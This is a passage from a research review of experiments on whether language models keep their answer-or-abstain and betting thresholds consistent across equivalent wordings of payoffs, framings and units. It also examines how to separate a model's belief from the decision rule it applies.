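The published plot covers Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra's fitted thresholds were closest to the instructed ones, and the gap grew as model capability fell. The weaker models' thresholds also differed systematically between wordings that should have been equivalent, and these models often needed a higher belief to accept a bet than to act under the other wordings. Smolin and Wilder describe these effects as largely absent in the strongest models.

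They don't report the size of the gaps or their uncertainty, so small wording effects could remain in the strongest models. The lowest thresholds may also be hard to locate in the Werewolf and forecasting tasks, where the event was true in 48% and 40% of cases, compared with 18% of the kidney test cases. If the language models rated few of those events as very unlikely, there would be little data near 5% to estimate where their choices switch.

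Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether the higher thresholds for bets are irrational, and they mention risk aversion as a possible justification. Giving extra weight to losses would produce the same pattern. For an agent that counts a lost point double, the threshold for a bet that wins 4 or loses 1 is 2/(4 + 2), or 33%. Its threshold under the error-cost wording would still be 20%, because both errors are losses and doubling them leaves their ratio the same. Alternatively, weaker models may avoid recommending gambles, especially on a patient's illness. If loss weighting is the cause, the threshold for a bet that wins r or loses 1 should follow 2/(r + 2), or a similar formula with a different weight, whereas a general reluctance to gamble need not follow any such formula.

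### Predicting choices under a new wording

The statistical model predicted the replies of highly capable language models well. When it used probability reports to predict decisions, or decisions to predict reports, its concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions ranked correctly, and guessing would score 0.5. The predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the replies. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

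This result provides little evidence about invariance, because each prompt had its own curve. A language model could be perfectly predictable even if it always required a 20% belief to screen a patient and a 30% belief to accept the matching bet.

Smolin and Wilder therefore ran a stricter test in which one curve had to serve for all the wordings:

logit(probability of acting) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

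Here τ is the threshold implied by the prompt. If α is 0, the model switches exactly at τ. Other values of α allow it to be too bold or too cautious, but only in the same way under every wording. The curve was fitted to two of the wordings and used to predict decisions under the third. For the most capable models, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which measures concordance for yes-or-no choices, was close to 1, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. These models remained highly predictable when the task was also left out of the fitting. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than those from a separate curve for each prompt.

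An AUROC close to 1 is weaker evidence of invariance than it may seem. If a model requires a higher belief to accept a bet, it still accepts the bets where its belief is highest, so the prediction can rank the cases correctly while greatly overestimating how many bets the model accepts. Explained variance is more informative because it falls when the predicted rate is wrong.

Random choices, rather than a wording effect, could account for the unexplained 20% to 40% of the variance. Suppose a model should act in half of the cases and makes the right choice 90% of the time. Knowing the right choice in every case would then explain only 64% of the variance in the model's choices. The results for the strongest models are therefore compatible with complete invariance plus noise, or with a modest wording effect and less noise.

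### Is declining a bet like abstaining?

Declining one of these bets has the same payoff structure as answering "I don't know", because both give up a possible gain to avoid a possible loss. The bet to win 4 points or lose 1 has the same payoffs as the main scoring rule in Kim and Jung's mathematics test.

The other two wordings don't offer an option with a guaranteed result. Deciding not to screen a patient could turn out to be wrong, and in the forecasting task the alternative to prioritizing Condition A is to prioritize Condition B. The higher thresholds for bets in weaker models might therefore reflect a preference for guaranteed results. If so, it could also make them abstain more when a quiz offers a fixed score for "I don't know", but these experiments don't test that.

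The uncertain event also differs, because whether a patient has kidney disease doesn't depend on what the model says, whereas the probability that its answer is correct depends on which answer it gives. In a yes-or-no case, a model with a credence of 0.2 in the disease has a credence of 0.8 in the answer "no disease". The model always has a credence of at least 0.5 in its better answer, so it should never abstain at thresholds of 33.3% or lower. But on an open question, such as when the Suez Canal opened, its credence in even the best answer may be only 0.1.

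In all of Smolin and Wilder's bets, the possible loss was also at most half the possible win, whereas a 75% threshold requires a loss three times the win. The models did face a demanding standard when r was 4, because not screening is then right only if the patient has more than an 80% chance of being healthy. But they never had to decline a bet that they were more likely to win than lose, as an agent must when it is 70% sure of an answer and the threshold is 75%.

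Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied a task closer to abstention. Their models could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer, and some prompts set a penalty for each kind of error and for deferring. For example, suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferring. To minimize its expected penalty, the model should diagnose the disease if its probability is above 50%, rule it out if the probability is below 12.5%, and defer in between.

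They inferred from the models' choices which costs the models had acted on. All the models, including GPT-5, struggled to adopt the costs in the instructions. This is a reason for caution about the good results for GPT-5.6 Terra, although Terra is newer and had to handle only one cost ratio and two options. The study also didn't compare equivalent wordings, so a model could have applied the same wrong costs under each wording.

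### Why the short-answer results look different

Moon found very large differences between wordings in small open models, while Smolin and Wilder found little difference in the strongest models. The two experiments differ in several ways. An earlier experiment by Yamin and colleagues shares some features with both. They gave small models eight equivalent descriptions of each decision.

| | Moon | Yamin and colleagues, eight descriptions | Smolin and Wilder |
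|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mostly 3 to 8 billion parameters, up to 32 billion | 2 to 12 billion parameters | Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Reasoning before the decision | Rarely | Tested with and without | Always |
| Uncertain event | The model's answer is correct | An outside event | An outside event |
| Thresholds | 50% to 99% | 9% to 91% | 5% to 33.3% |

Model strength clearly affects how much thresholds vary with wording. Smolin and Wilder gave all nine of their models the same prompts, and all nine reasoned before choosing, but the weaker models' thresholds still differed between wordings. Moon's models are closer to these weaker models than to GPT-5.6 Terra, so the two experiments largely agree about weaker models.

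Stronger models can still do badly on quiz questions with high thresholds. Moon quotes scores for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 from the case study by Kalai and colleagues. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but on the deduction scale, where always abstaining scores 0, they averaged between −0.05 and −0.31 points per question at a 75% threshold and between −1.01 and −1.50 at 90%.

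But these scores don't necessarily conflict with Smolin and Wilder's findings, since an overconfident model can lose points even when its choices are consistent with its reported probabilities. Fitted thresholds can't reveal overconfidence because they are calculated from those choices and probabilities, without checking whether the model's answers are correct.

Reasoning is another likely cause of the contrast. When Yamin and colleagues asked six small models for an immediate reply, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it gave in the same reply. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. With step-by-step reasoning, the rate fell to between 5% and 8% for Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.5 4B and Qwen3.5 9B. For the smaller models, it was still between 15% and 50%.

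However, the reasoning prompt instructed the models to calculate the expected value of each option from their probability and the payoffs, then choose the better one. Smolin and Wilder's prompts only asked for reasoning. The improvement therefore shows that some small models can do the calculation when instructed to, but not that they would do it without that instruction.

The same experiment suggests that high thresholds are not the main obstacle, at least for decisions about outside events. Two of its five thresholds were above 50%, at 83% and 91%. All five appeared equally often, and the error rates of 5% to 8% cover all of them. Even if these three models had made every mistake at the two high thresholds, they would have chosen wrongly there 12% to 20% of the time.

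The remaining factor is the need to judge one's own answer. In a quiz, a new wording can change both which answer the model considers and whether it gives that answer, while a patient's profile and the question about it stay the same under every wording. None of these three experiments compares the two kinds of event with the same models and thresholds. The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who found that models far more often turned down gambles that could only lose points than science questions with the same payoffs.

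## Money, payoff size and gain or loss wording

An evaluator can also redescribe an error penalty by multiplying all the payoffs by the same number, stating them in dollars instead of points, or speaking of gains instead of losses. Researchers have tested these changes mainly with games, lotteries and requests for advice. Some of these tests change more than the description, which limits what they can show about abstention.

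### Payoff size

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the implied threshold. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested rescaling, which was predicted to have no effect, on five commercial models playing the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

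The prompt presented the game as a criminal interrogation in which each player's goal was to minimize its total penalty. If both players cooperated, each received a penalty of 2. If both defected, each received 6. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator received 10. Two copies of the same model played each game for ten rounds.

Han and colleagues multiplied the penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. They also varied the prompt language and told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. The table shows each model's cooperation rates at the factors where it cooperated least and most, across 10,000 games in total.

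| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |

Some gap between the lowest and highest rates would appear even if payoff size had no effect on a model. Han and colleagues shuffled the payoff labels among the games 2,000 times to see how large a gap chance could produce. For four models, no shuffle produced a gap as large as the real one, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 only a few did.

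Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more as payoffs grew, while Qwen3 cooperated slightly less. Most of the change occurred at factors of 1 or below, and larger factors had no consistent effect across models.

Two other studies found little effect of rescaling. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave models a single-round prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar its decision-making was to the other player's, from 0% to 100%. A similar player is likely to make the same choice, so by their calculation cooperating has the higher expected payoff when similarity exceeds 50%, whatever the payoff scale. The task therefore resembles an answer-or-abstain decision in which the prompt supplies the probability. Multiplying the payoffs by 3 or 10 did not qualitatively change the decisions of five models.

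In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models three psychological tests of decision-making. As a robustness check, they multiplied GPT-4o's scores by a constant or added a constant, and its behavior stayed qualitatively the same. Adding a constant to every payoff is relevant to error penalties because it can turn a deduction for wrong answers into a credit for abstaining. But they ran each variant only 10 times with one model, so they could have missed moderate effects.

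### Why the rescaling results differ

The studies may conflict less than they appear to, because Kundu and colleagues only increased the payoffs, by factors of 3 and 10, whereas Han and colleagues found the largest changes at factors of 1 or below.

The choice of models also matters. Grok 4.20, the most sensitive model in the larger rescaling experiment, took part in the similarity experiment but not in its rescaling test. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model in both rescaling experiments, and its cooperation rate varied by just 8 percentage points in the larger one. Kundu and colleagues took 10 samples at each similarity level, which gives a standard error of about 16 points when a model cooperates half the time, so an 8-point change would be hard to detect. At many similarity levels, the models also always or never cooperated, which could happen if a strong reason for one choice outweighed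 a small effect of payoff size.

Parts of the prompt that don't scale with the payoffs could also matter. If a model gives as much weight to acting on its cooperative persona as to avoiding 1 unit of penalty, it would defect against a cooperator at the original scale, where defecting saves 2 units. With the same weights, it would cooperate at a tenth of that scale, because defecting would save only 0.2 units.

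However, Han and colleagues' results contradict that explanation's prediction that a cooperative persona should increase cooperation most when the penalties are tiny. At factors of 0.01 and 0.1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. The difference was 46 percentage points for Gemini, which cooperated 22 points more with the cooperative persona at larger factors.

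Another possible cause is the way the numbers are written. Payoffs below 1 are less common in text, and models break decimals into different tokens from whole numbers. Han and colleagues think this is consistent with the changes being concentrated at small payoffs, but their experiment can't separate the effect of a number's size from that of its format.

Decimals could also affect comparisons between error penalties. At a 75% threshold, the deduction rule uses whole numbers (1 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining), while the abstention credit uses 1, 0 and 0.75. An evaluator could remove this difference by multiplying the abstention credit's payoffs by 4, which gives 4 points for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 3 for abstaining. This keeps the threshold at 75% and makes the gap between the best and worst payoffs 4 points, the same as under the deduction rule.

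The rescaling test by Zong and colleagues is still the most direct evidence on payoff size and abstention. GPT-5 mini's abstention rate varied far less in that test than Grok's cooperation rate did in the games, but the test didn't include scaling factors below 1.

### Gain and loss wording

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether advice changes when a prompt gives the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. In one example, a user with $20,000 in savings is considering investing $8,000 in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it won't. The model recommends "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

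The benchmark contains 240 scenarios about health, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights, each with four probabilities of success from 20% to 80%. Seven models gave different recommendations for the two versions in 32.4% of comparisons overall. The rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, and was 33.4% for GPT-5.

Only 0.6% of comparisons switched directly between "yes" and "no". The most common change from the gain version to the loss version was from "uncertain" to "no", followed by "yes" to "uncertain". These two shifts made up 92% of all changes, so the loss wording mostly made the advice more negative.

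Random variation accounts for only a small part of this. In a follow-up with three models and more conversational prompts, two runs of the same version disagreed 7.1% of the time, while a gain version and a loss version disagreed 34.3% of the time.

An "uncertain" recommendation looks like an abstention, and the loss wording moved more replies out of "uncertain" than into it. The prompts gave no payoffs, and whether a 60% chance of success justifies an investment depends on what the user could gain or lose. A model could therefore reasonably apply almost any threshold, but it should apply the same one to the gain and loss versions.

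Zhang and colleagues also tried two ways of reducing the effect. In the follow-up with conversational prompts, the share of recommendations that changed fell from 34.2% to 22.8% when the model was instructed to identify both probabilities and ignore whether the outcome was phrased positively or negatively. It fell to 6.7%, about the same as the disagreement between repeated runs, when the prompt stated both probabilities.

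The second remedy worked better, but it made the two prompts identical. Both now gave a 60% chance of success followed by a 40% chance of failure, so any remaining changes in the advice had to be random. This remedy is a practical way to get consistent advice, but it doesn't make the model itself insensitive to wording. An evaluator could similarly convert every error penalty into the same threshold sentence before the model sees it. The results would no longer depend on the original wording, but they could still depend on how the standard sentence is phrased.

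Gain and loss wording may have less influence on models that calculate with stated payoffs. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices such as one between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain 3,500, then changed the wins to losses. In both versions, models trained for reasoning behaved much like an agent that maximizes expected payoff, while conversational models were sensitive to the change.

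Changing wins to losses isn't a rewording, because it changes the outcomes. An agent that maximizes expected payoff would choose an 80% chance of winning 5,000, an average of 4,000, over a certain win of 3,500, but would choose a certain loss of 3,500 over an 80% chance of losing 5,000. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if its choice reverses in this way. A strongly risk-averse agent would choose the certain amount both times, so it would count as inconsistent even though its preferences were coherent.

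Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was in the group that handled gains and losses consistently in the lotteries, but it changed 32.6% of its recommendations in the main advice benchmark. The lotteries may have been easier because they stated payoffs from which the model could calculate an answer. Prompts with error penalties also state such payoffs.

The advice experiment varied the wording of a probability in the prompt, not the penalty for an error. A closer test for abstention would compare "answer only if your chance of being right is above 75%" with "answer only if your chance of being wrong is below 25%". These instructions set the same rule, so a preference for avoiding losses couldn't justify different decisions.

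### Betting against market odds

A bet can express an error penalty, but market odds add information. Suppose a prediction market puts the probability that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 at 75%. Betting on "Yes" risks 75 cents to win 25 cents, the same ratio as risking 3 points to win 1, so the break-even credence is again 75%. But the market price is also evidence that other traders think 1869 is probably right, and a 3-point deduction provides no such evidence.

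In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) used market odds to test whether models act on their stated confidence. They asked seven models for the probabilities of 366 future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate prompt, they gave each model the market's probability and a hypothetical $100, and told it to place a bet that maximized its utility. One version of the prompt specified linear utility, which values every dollar equally, and another specified logarithmic utility.

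No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side implied by its earlier confidence. The GPT models bet on the opposite side more than half the time. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than a bet of zero would have been.

The models could do the basic task. In a warm-up, all except Gemma 2 9B chose the correct side every time when betting on a fair coin at market odds of 25% or 75%. When they bet on real events, the directions they chose under linear and logarithmic utility had a correlation of about 90%, so those bets weren't random either.

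Trust in the market could explain some of the mismatch. Suppose a model's own estimate is 70% and the market price implies 50%. With logarithmic utility, the best bet is $40 on "Yes". A model that gave equal weight to both figures would lower its credence to 60% and bet $20. That bet would look too cautious given its original estimate but would fit its new credence. With linear utility, the model should bet the full $100 in either case.

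Averaging the two figures can't explain a bet on the opposite side, because the average always lies between the market's probability and the model's own, but some other ways of combining evidence can. Suppose a model starts from even odds, estimates 20% on its own, and treats a market price of 10% as independent evidence against the event. Combining the two gives a probability of about 3%. That is below the market price, so the model should bet on "No", even though its original 20% favored "Yes".

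Pal and colleagues discouraged this kind of trust by telling the models that the market was inefficient and might not reflect the true odds, but a model could still reasonably learn something from an imperfect market. The prompt also required a bet, so a model that saw no advantage had no equivalent of answering "I don't know". In Smolin and Wilder's bets, models could decline, and the odds gave no evidence about the event because the experimenters set the payoffs.

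### Dollars instead of points

The quiz experiments by Moon, Zong and colleagues, Kim and Jung, and Wu and colleagues all scored errors in points. Studies of money in other tasks can suggest why a dollar penalty might change a model's decisions, but they don't measure how often it would do so in a quiz.

A unit's name can affect a model's choices when the prompt links it to people's preferences. Yechiam and Tarabeih (*Mimicry Without Understanding*, 2026) invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that the two had exactly the same value but that people preferred one of them, for example choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability and a guaranteed amount of one currency.

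When the certain amount was 10, it was worth the same in either currency, but 37.5% of the simulated participants accepted it only in the popular currency. When the amount was 5, half the lottery's value, 17.0% still did so.

In a second experiment, the prompt said only that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone should choose the 12 Tenits if the currencies are equal, so this preference, unlike a currency's general popularity, gives a model little reason to infer a hidden advantage. The models still preferred the chosen currency about as strongly as before.

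This result doesn't imply that changing "points" to "dollars" would shift a threshold. The lottery and the certain amount mixed the two currencies in different proportions, so valuing Tenits more highly changed which option was better. A typical error penalty states all its payoffs in one unit. If a model valued a dollar 20% more than a point, all three payoffs would be scaled by 1.2 and the threshold would stay the same. A simple preference for one unit would matter only if the prompt mixed units, for example by awarding points for correct answers and deducting dollars for wrong ones.

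Risk aversion is a better reason for treating money differently. An agent that values each extra dollar less than the one before, but values every point equally, can use a 75% threshold for points and a higher one for dollars without being inconsistent.

Small stakes make this explanation much less plausible. If an agent with logarithmic utility has $1,000, its threshold for risking $3 to win $1 is barely above 75%. The threshold would reach 85% only if the agent had about $4.35 in total, in which case one wrong answer would cost it more than two thirds of its wealth.

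Answering many questions doesn't make such caution much more reasonable. If an agent with a calibrated credence of 0.8 answers 100 independent questions at these stakes, it gains $20 on average and has only about a 9% chance of losing money overall. A model might still imagine that it is acting for someone with very little money, but stating the person's wealth in the prompt would make this less likely.

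Models can also be cautious when no money is involved. In one test, Li and colleagues had players bet a share of their points on whether a coin was in a red or blue box. Betting the maximum, 95%, on the more common color gave the highest expected score. GPT-4o generally bet less than 50%, and its bets changed little with the odds. By contrast, a player maximizing expected logarithmic utility would bet about 20% of their points when 6 of the 10 boxes were the same color, and about 80% when 9 were.

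An agent that gives extra weight to losses can be cautious even at small stakes. Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated this weight by offering models coin tosses that would either win $6 or lose an amount that varied from below $6 to above it. GPT-4o weighted losses about 1.09 times as heavily as gains. After it read a scientific abstract reporting strong loss aversion in people, the estimate rose to 1.79. If a right answer won $1 and a wrong answer lost $3, these weights would raise the confidence needed to answer from 75% to about 77% and 84% respectively.

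Comparing deductions with abstention credits, in both points and dollars, would help separate these explanations. Extra weight on losses should raise the threshold for deductions but not for credits. The diminishing value of money should have almost no effect when only a few dollars are at stake, but should raise the threshold at larger stakes. If a model used a higher threshold for dollars than for points under both rules, even with only a few dollars at stake, neither explanation would account for the difference.

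## Whether wording changes the belief or the rule applied to it

If a model abstains more under one of two equivalent wordings, that wording may have lowered its confidence in its answers or raised the confidence threshold for answering. The model may also be choosing less consistently between answering and abstaining. Abstention rates alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, because each can produce the same increase.

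### Belief, threshold and noise

Suppose a model answers when its credence c plus random noise exceeds the threshold t it applies, which may differ from the threshold the payoffs imply. If the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the model answers with probability Φ((c − t)/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

Suppose the model's credence on the Suez question is 0.80, the threshold is 0.75 and the noise is 0.10. The ratio is then 0.5, so the model abstains on 31% of runs. A new wording can halve the ratio to 0.25 by changing any of the three quantities, which raises abstention to 40%. The last column adds a question on which the model's credence starts at 0.70.

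| Effect of the new wording | Abstention on the Suez question | Abstention on the less certain question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 69% |
| Lowers each credence by 0.025 | 40% | 77% |
| Raises the threshold by 0.025 | 40% | 77% |
| Doubles the noise | 40% | 60% |

Adding the less certain question reveals a change in noise. More noise moves the abstention rate on every question toward 50%, so the model abstains less on questions where it used to abstain most of the time. Repeating the Suez question alone won't identify the cause, no matter how many times it is asked.

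The formula depends only on the gap between credence and threshold, so no number of decisions can distinguish a fall of 0.025 in every credence from an equal rise in the threshold. The experimenter needs separate information about the belief, and can get it by stating a probability in the prompt, asking the model for one under each wording, or intervening on the model's internal state.

A wording might also raise some credences and lower others. Flips between answering and abstaining would then go in both directions, as they do when noise increases. Running each wording several times can distinguish the two cases, because extra noise makes runs of the same wording disagree more often, while a stable change in credences need not.

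### Stating the probability in the prompt

Moon tried to hold the model's belief constant by telling it how likely its answer was to be correct. Each prompt contained a question, the answer the model had given when it wasn't allowed to abstain, and a sentence such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 80%". Moon then stated the rule from the *Nature* article with a threshold of 50%, 75% or 90%, and asked the model to pick one letter to give the answer or another to abstain. Moon used 50 questions and seven stated probabilities from 20% to 95%, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to the letter for giving the answer, averaged over both orders of the options.

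Moon's responsiveness score compares the 50% and 90% thresholds. At stated probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%, an agent that follows the rule answers under the 50% threshold and abstains under the 90% threshold. At 20%, 40% and 95%, it makes the same choice under both. The score is the average fall in the probability of answering in the first group minus the average fall in the second, which gives 1 for a rule-follower and 0 for a model unaffected by the threshold. Without the subtraction, a model that became 20 percentage points less likely to answer whenever the rule contained a larger number would appear to be applying the threshold.

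The 12 small checkpoints averaged 0.037. They barely used the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability to compare with it.

The score exaggerates the failure because it penalizes gradual responses as well as misplaced thresholds. Moon fitted logistic curves to the choices. A model whose curves crossed 50% at the right thresholds would score 0.22 with a slope of 1 on the log-odds scale and 0.89 with a slope of 5. The checkpoints' slopes ranged from 0.02 to 0.98, so none could have scored well even with the right thresholds.

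Slope aside, the fitted thresholds also failed to rise as much as the stated ones. For the final OLMo 3 checkpoint, the threshold was 0.33 with no rule, and 0.55, 0.64 and 0.68 under rules of 50%, 75% and 90%. Stating a rule made this model stricter, but between the 50% and 90% rules its threshold rose by 0.13 instead of 0.40. For the final Tulu 3 checkpoint, the estimated threshold fell from 0.11 to 0.05 as the stated one rose, although these estimates lie below the lowest probability Moon tested.

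The probe also assumes that the model uses the probability in the prompt as its belief. Moon checked this by estimating how much each model's choices depended on the stated probability and how much on its own P(True) for the same answer. The stated probability had 89% to 98% of the combined weight in the OLMo 3 checkpoints, but only 42% to 55% in the Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 checkpoints. If a model's own P(True) is 95% and the prompt says 60%, equal weights on the log-odds scale produce a working belief of about 84%. The model would then answer at a 75% threshold and appear to break the rule, even though it had applied the rule correctly to a belief that the prompt only partly determined.

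When the prompt left out the question and answer and mentioned only that the model had a candidate answer to a quiz question, the model had no belief of its own to weigh, and the average score rose to 0.182. The Tulu 3 checkpoints improved most, from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51, as expected if their own beliefs had been interfering. But the OLMo 3 checkpoints also improved, from 0.04–0.09 to 0.14–0.17, even though they had mostly accepted the stated probability. So a real question seems to disrupt the use of the rule in some other way as well.

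Among the larger models, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 with the questions present, on a smaller set of 20. Yet when it had to answer or abstain without being given a probability, and the line offering "I abstain" was included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention by only 3.4 percentage points. One explanation is that it can compare a given probability with a threshold but doesn't produce or consult one when none is given. Another is that few of its credences were between 50% and 90%, so even perfect compliance would hardly change its abstention rate. The probe can't distinguish between these explanations because it replaces the model's own credence with a given probability.

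Moon varied the number in the rule but not the wording around it. The same probe could test equivalent wordings, for example with the probability fixed at 80% in the prompt. If a model accepts this figure, answers under "wrong answers lose 3 points", and abstains under "answer only if you are more than 75% sure", the wording must have changed the threshold or the noise.

### Asking for a probability alongside the decision

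Wang and colleagues built RiskEval, a benchmark in which the prompt gives the penalty for a wrong answer. In one version, the model decides whether to answer and also reports its own confidence, rather than being given one. They tested ten models from 2025 on grade-school mathematics, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields.

Neither stated confidence nor abstention changed much as the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 to 100 points. Confidence should not change, since the penalty is not evidence about the answer, but abstention should have increased because the confidence needed to justify answering rises to 99%. To the extent that stated confidence measures belief, the problem is in the rule for deciding when to abstain.

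On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 points or more, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, but the penalties implied a confidence threshold for answering of at least 91%. Only 26% of its decisions to answer or abstain were the ones its stated confidence called for. Telling models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' decisions and applied the threshold implied by the penalty to the models' stated confidence. On a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty and gives 0 for always abstaining, GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved but stayed below 0, so they would still have lost points by following their stated confidence. This means the models were overconfident, in addition to the earlier finding that they did not adjust their decisions to the penalty.

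Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's true credence might fit its decisions better than the number it reports. If GPT-5-mini's true credence were 99% for answers it rated at 67%, it would have been following the rule, but with badly mistaken beliefs.

Stated confidence can serve as a measure of belief across wordings only if it is stable under paraphrase, so Zong and colleagues tested whether it is. They gave GPT-4o mini the PopQA questions with four versions of a prompt that asked for an answer and a confidence. The stated confidences were about equally accurate as forecasts of whether the answer was correct under all four versions, and their correlation with the probabilities of the answer's tokens stayed between 0.52 and 0.55. Changing the confidence scale from 0–1 to 0–20 or 0–100 also made little difference.

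The PopQA averages cover thousands of questions, so they could hide large changes on individual ones. Results on multiple-choice questions were also less uniform. For history questions, the calibration error of stated confidence ranged from 0.28 to 0.35 across five paraphrases, while the share of wrong answers stayed between 41% and 44%. More importantly, the paraphrases reworded the request for confidence and didn't mention payoffs, so the results don't show whether redescribing a penalty changes the model's belief.

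Zong and colleagues' ablations, which remove one part of the full prompt at a time, come a little closer to separating the belief from the rule. Removing the general principles made GPT-5 mini abstain less but raised the calibration error of its stated confidence only from 0.10 to 0.12, which looks like a change in the rule. Removing the payoffs lowered abstention from 44% to 24% and raised the error to 0.17, so mentioning stakes at all may have affected the confidence reports too. Neither change preserves the decision problem, and for withheld answers the model gave its confidence after it had abstained, so the decision could have influenced the report.

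Asking a model for a probability can also change the decision that the probability is meant to explain. GPT-5 mini abstained far more often when Zong and colleagues dropped the request for confidence. An experimenter studying why two ordinary prompts lead to different decisions should therefore collect the probabilities and the decisions in separate conversations.

### Intervening inside the model

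Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, describe abstention with the same three parts: an internal confidence, a threshold it is compared with, and a "policy temperature" that determines how sharply the model switches from abstaining to answering. They turned the SimpleQA benchmark's factual questions into four-option multiple choice. They recorded how much probability the model gave its chosen option when it had to answer, then offered abstention as a fifth option.

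The researchers changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly with a method called activation steering. They took 25 questions on which the model's probability for its best answer far exceeded its probability for abstaining, and 25 on which the margin was small. They used the average difference between the model's activations on the two sets as a direction, which they added to or subtracted from its activations while it processed 500 new questions. The model abstained on 28% of these questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence.

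Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the pathways that might produce it, to test whether steering had changed the model's confidence or the rule applied to it. They attributed 67% of the effect to a redistribution of probability between the answers and the abstention option, and a further 26% to a change in how likely the model was to abstain at a given probability for its best answer.

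That split depends heavily on how they define confidence. They measure redistribution as the change in the margin between the best answer and the abstention option, but Gemma outputs whichever option is most probable, so the sign of this margin determines whether it abstains. They also used this margin to choose the steering direction. An intervention that made Gemma less likely to abstain without changing its estimate of whether any answer was correct would therefore count as a shift in confidence. The experiment is strong evidence that an internal state controls abstention, but weaker evidence that this state is a belief about correctness.

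The researchers then varied the rule by telling models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. The threshold at which it answered half the time was roughly 1.8 times its confidence minus 98 percentage points. For an agent following the instruction exactly, that threshold would equal its confidence. By this equation, GPT-4o would abstain half the time at a threshold of 46% when its confidence was 80%, and at a threshold of 75% when its confidence was about 96%.

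The model's confidence, recorded earlier when it could not abstain, still predicted its decisions at every instructed threshold. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the instruction mainly changes the rule and leaves confidence largely unchanged. But a measurement taken before the instruction can't show whether the instruction changed the model's confidence. If a higher threshold lowered the model's confidence in every answer by the same amount, the earlier measurements would still rank the questions correctly and predict the decisions just as well.

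The wording may also have changed which answer the belief was about. In 18% of trials with an instructed threshold, the most probable answer was no longer the one GPT-4o had originally chosen. A credence of 0.8 that the canal opened in 1869 does little to explain the model's decision if 1859 is the most probable answer under the new prompt.

Their clearest result about wording came from a problem with Gemma 3 27B. The threshold instruction that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on this model, which abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34% above that. They had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction that kept its meaning. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of these produced abstention rates above 80%, including one at 100%.

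A change in belief can't easily explain those differences. No degree of belief exceeds 100%, so the instruction requires Gemma to abstain unless it is completely certain. Evidently, only some of the paraphrases led Gemma to apply the rule. Kumaran and colleagues used the most effective paraphrase for their main results on this model, so those results describe its behavior under a favorable wording.

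### What stated confidence measures

Asking a model for a probability separates its belief from the rule applied to it only if the reported probability reflects the belief alone. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, gives reason to doubt that it does. Eight models answered questions and reported their confidence without knowing that a decision would follow. Each model then saw its answer again and either committed to showing it to a user or replied "I don't know".

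Stated confidence predicted this later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran measured both with the AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. Across 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and confidence format, the AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. The probability the model gave its chosen option, read from its output tokens, did not reliably predict one better than the other.

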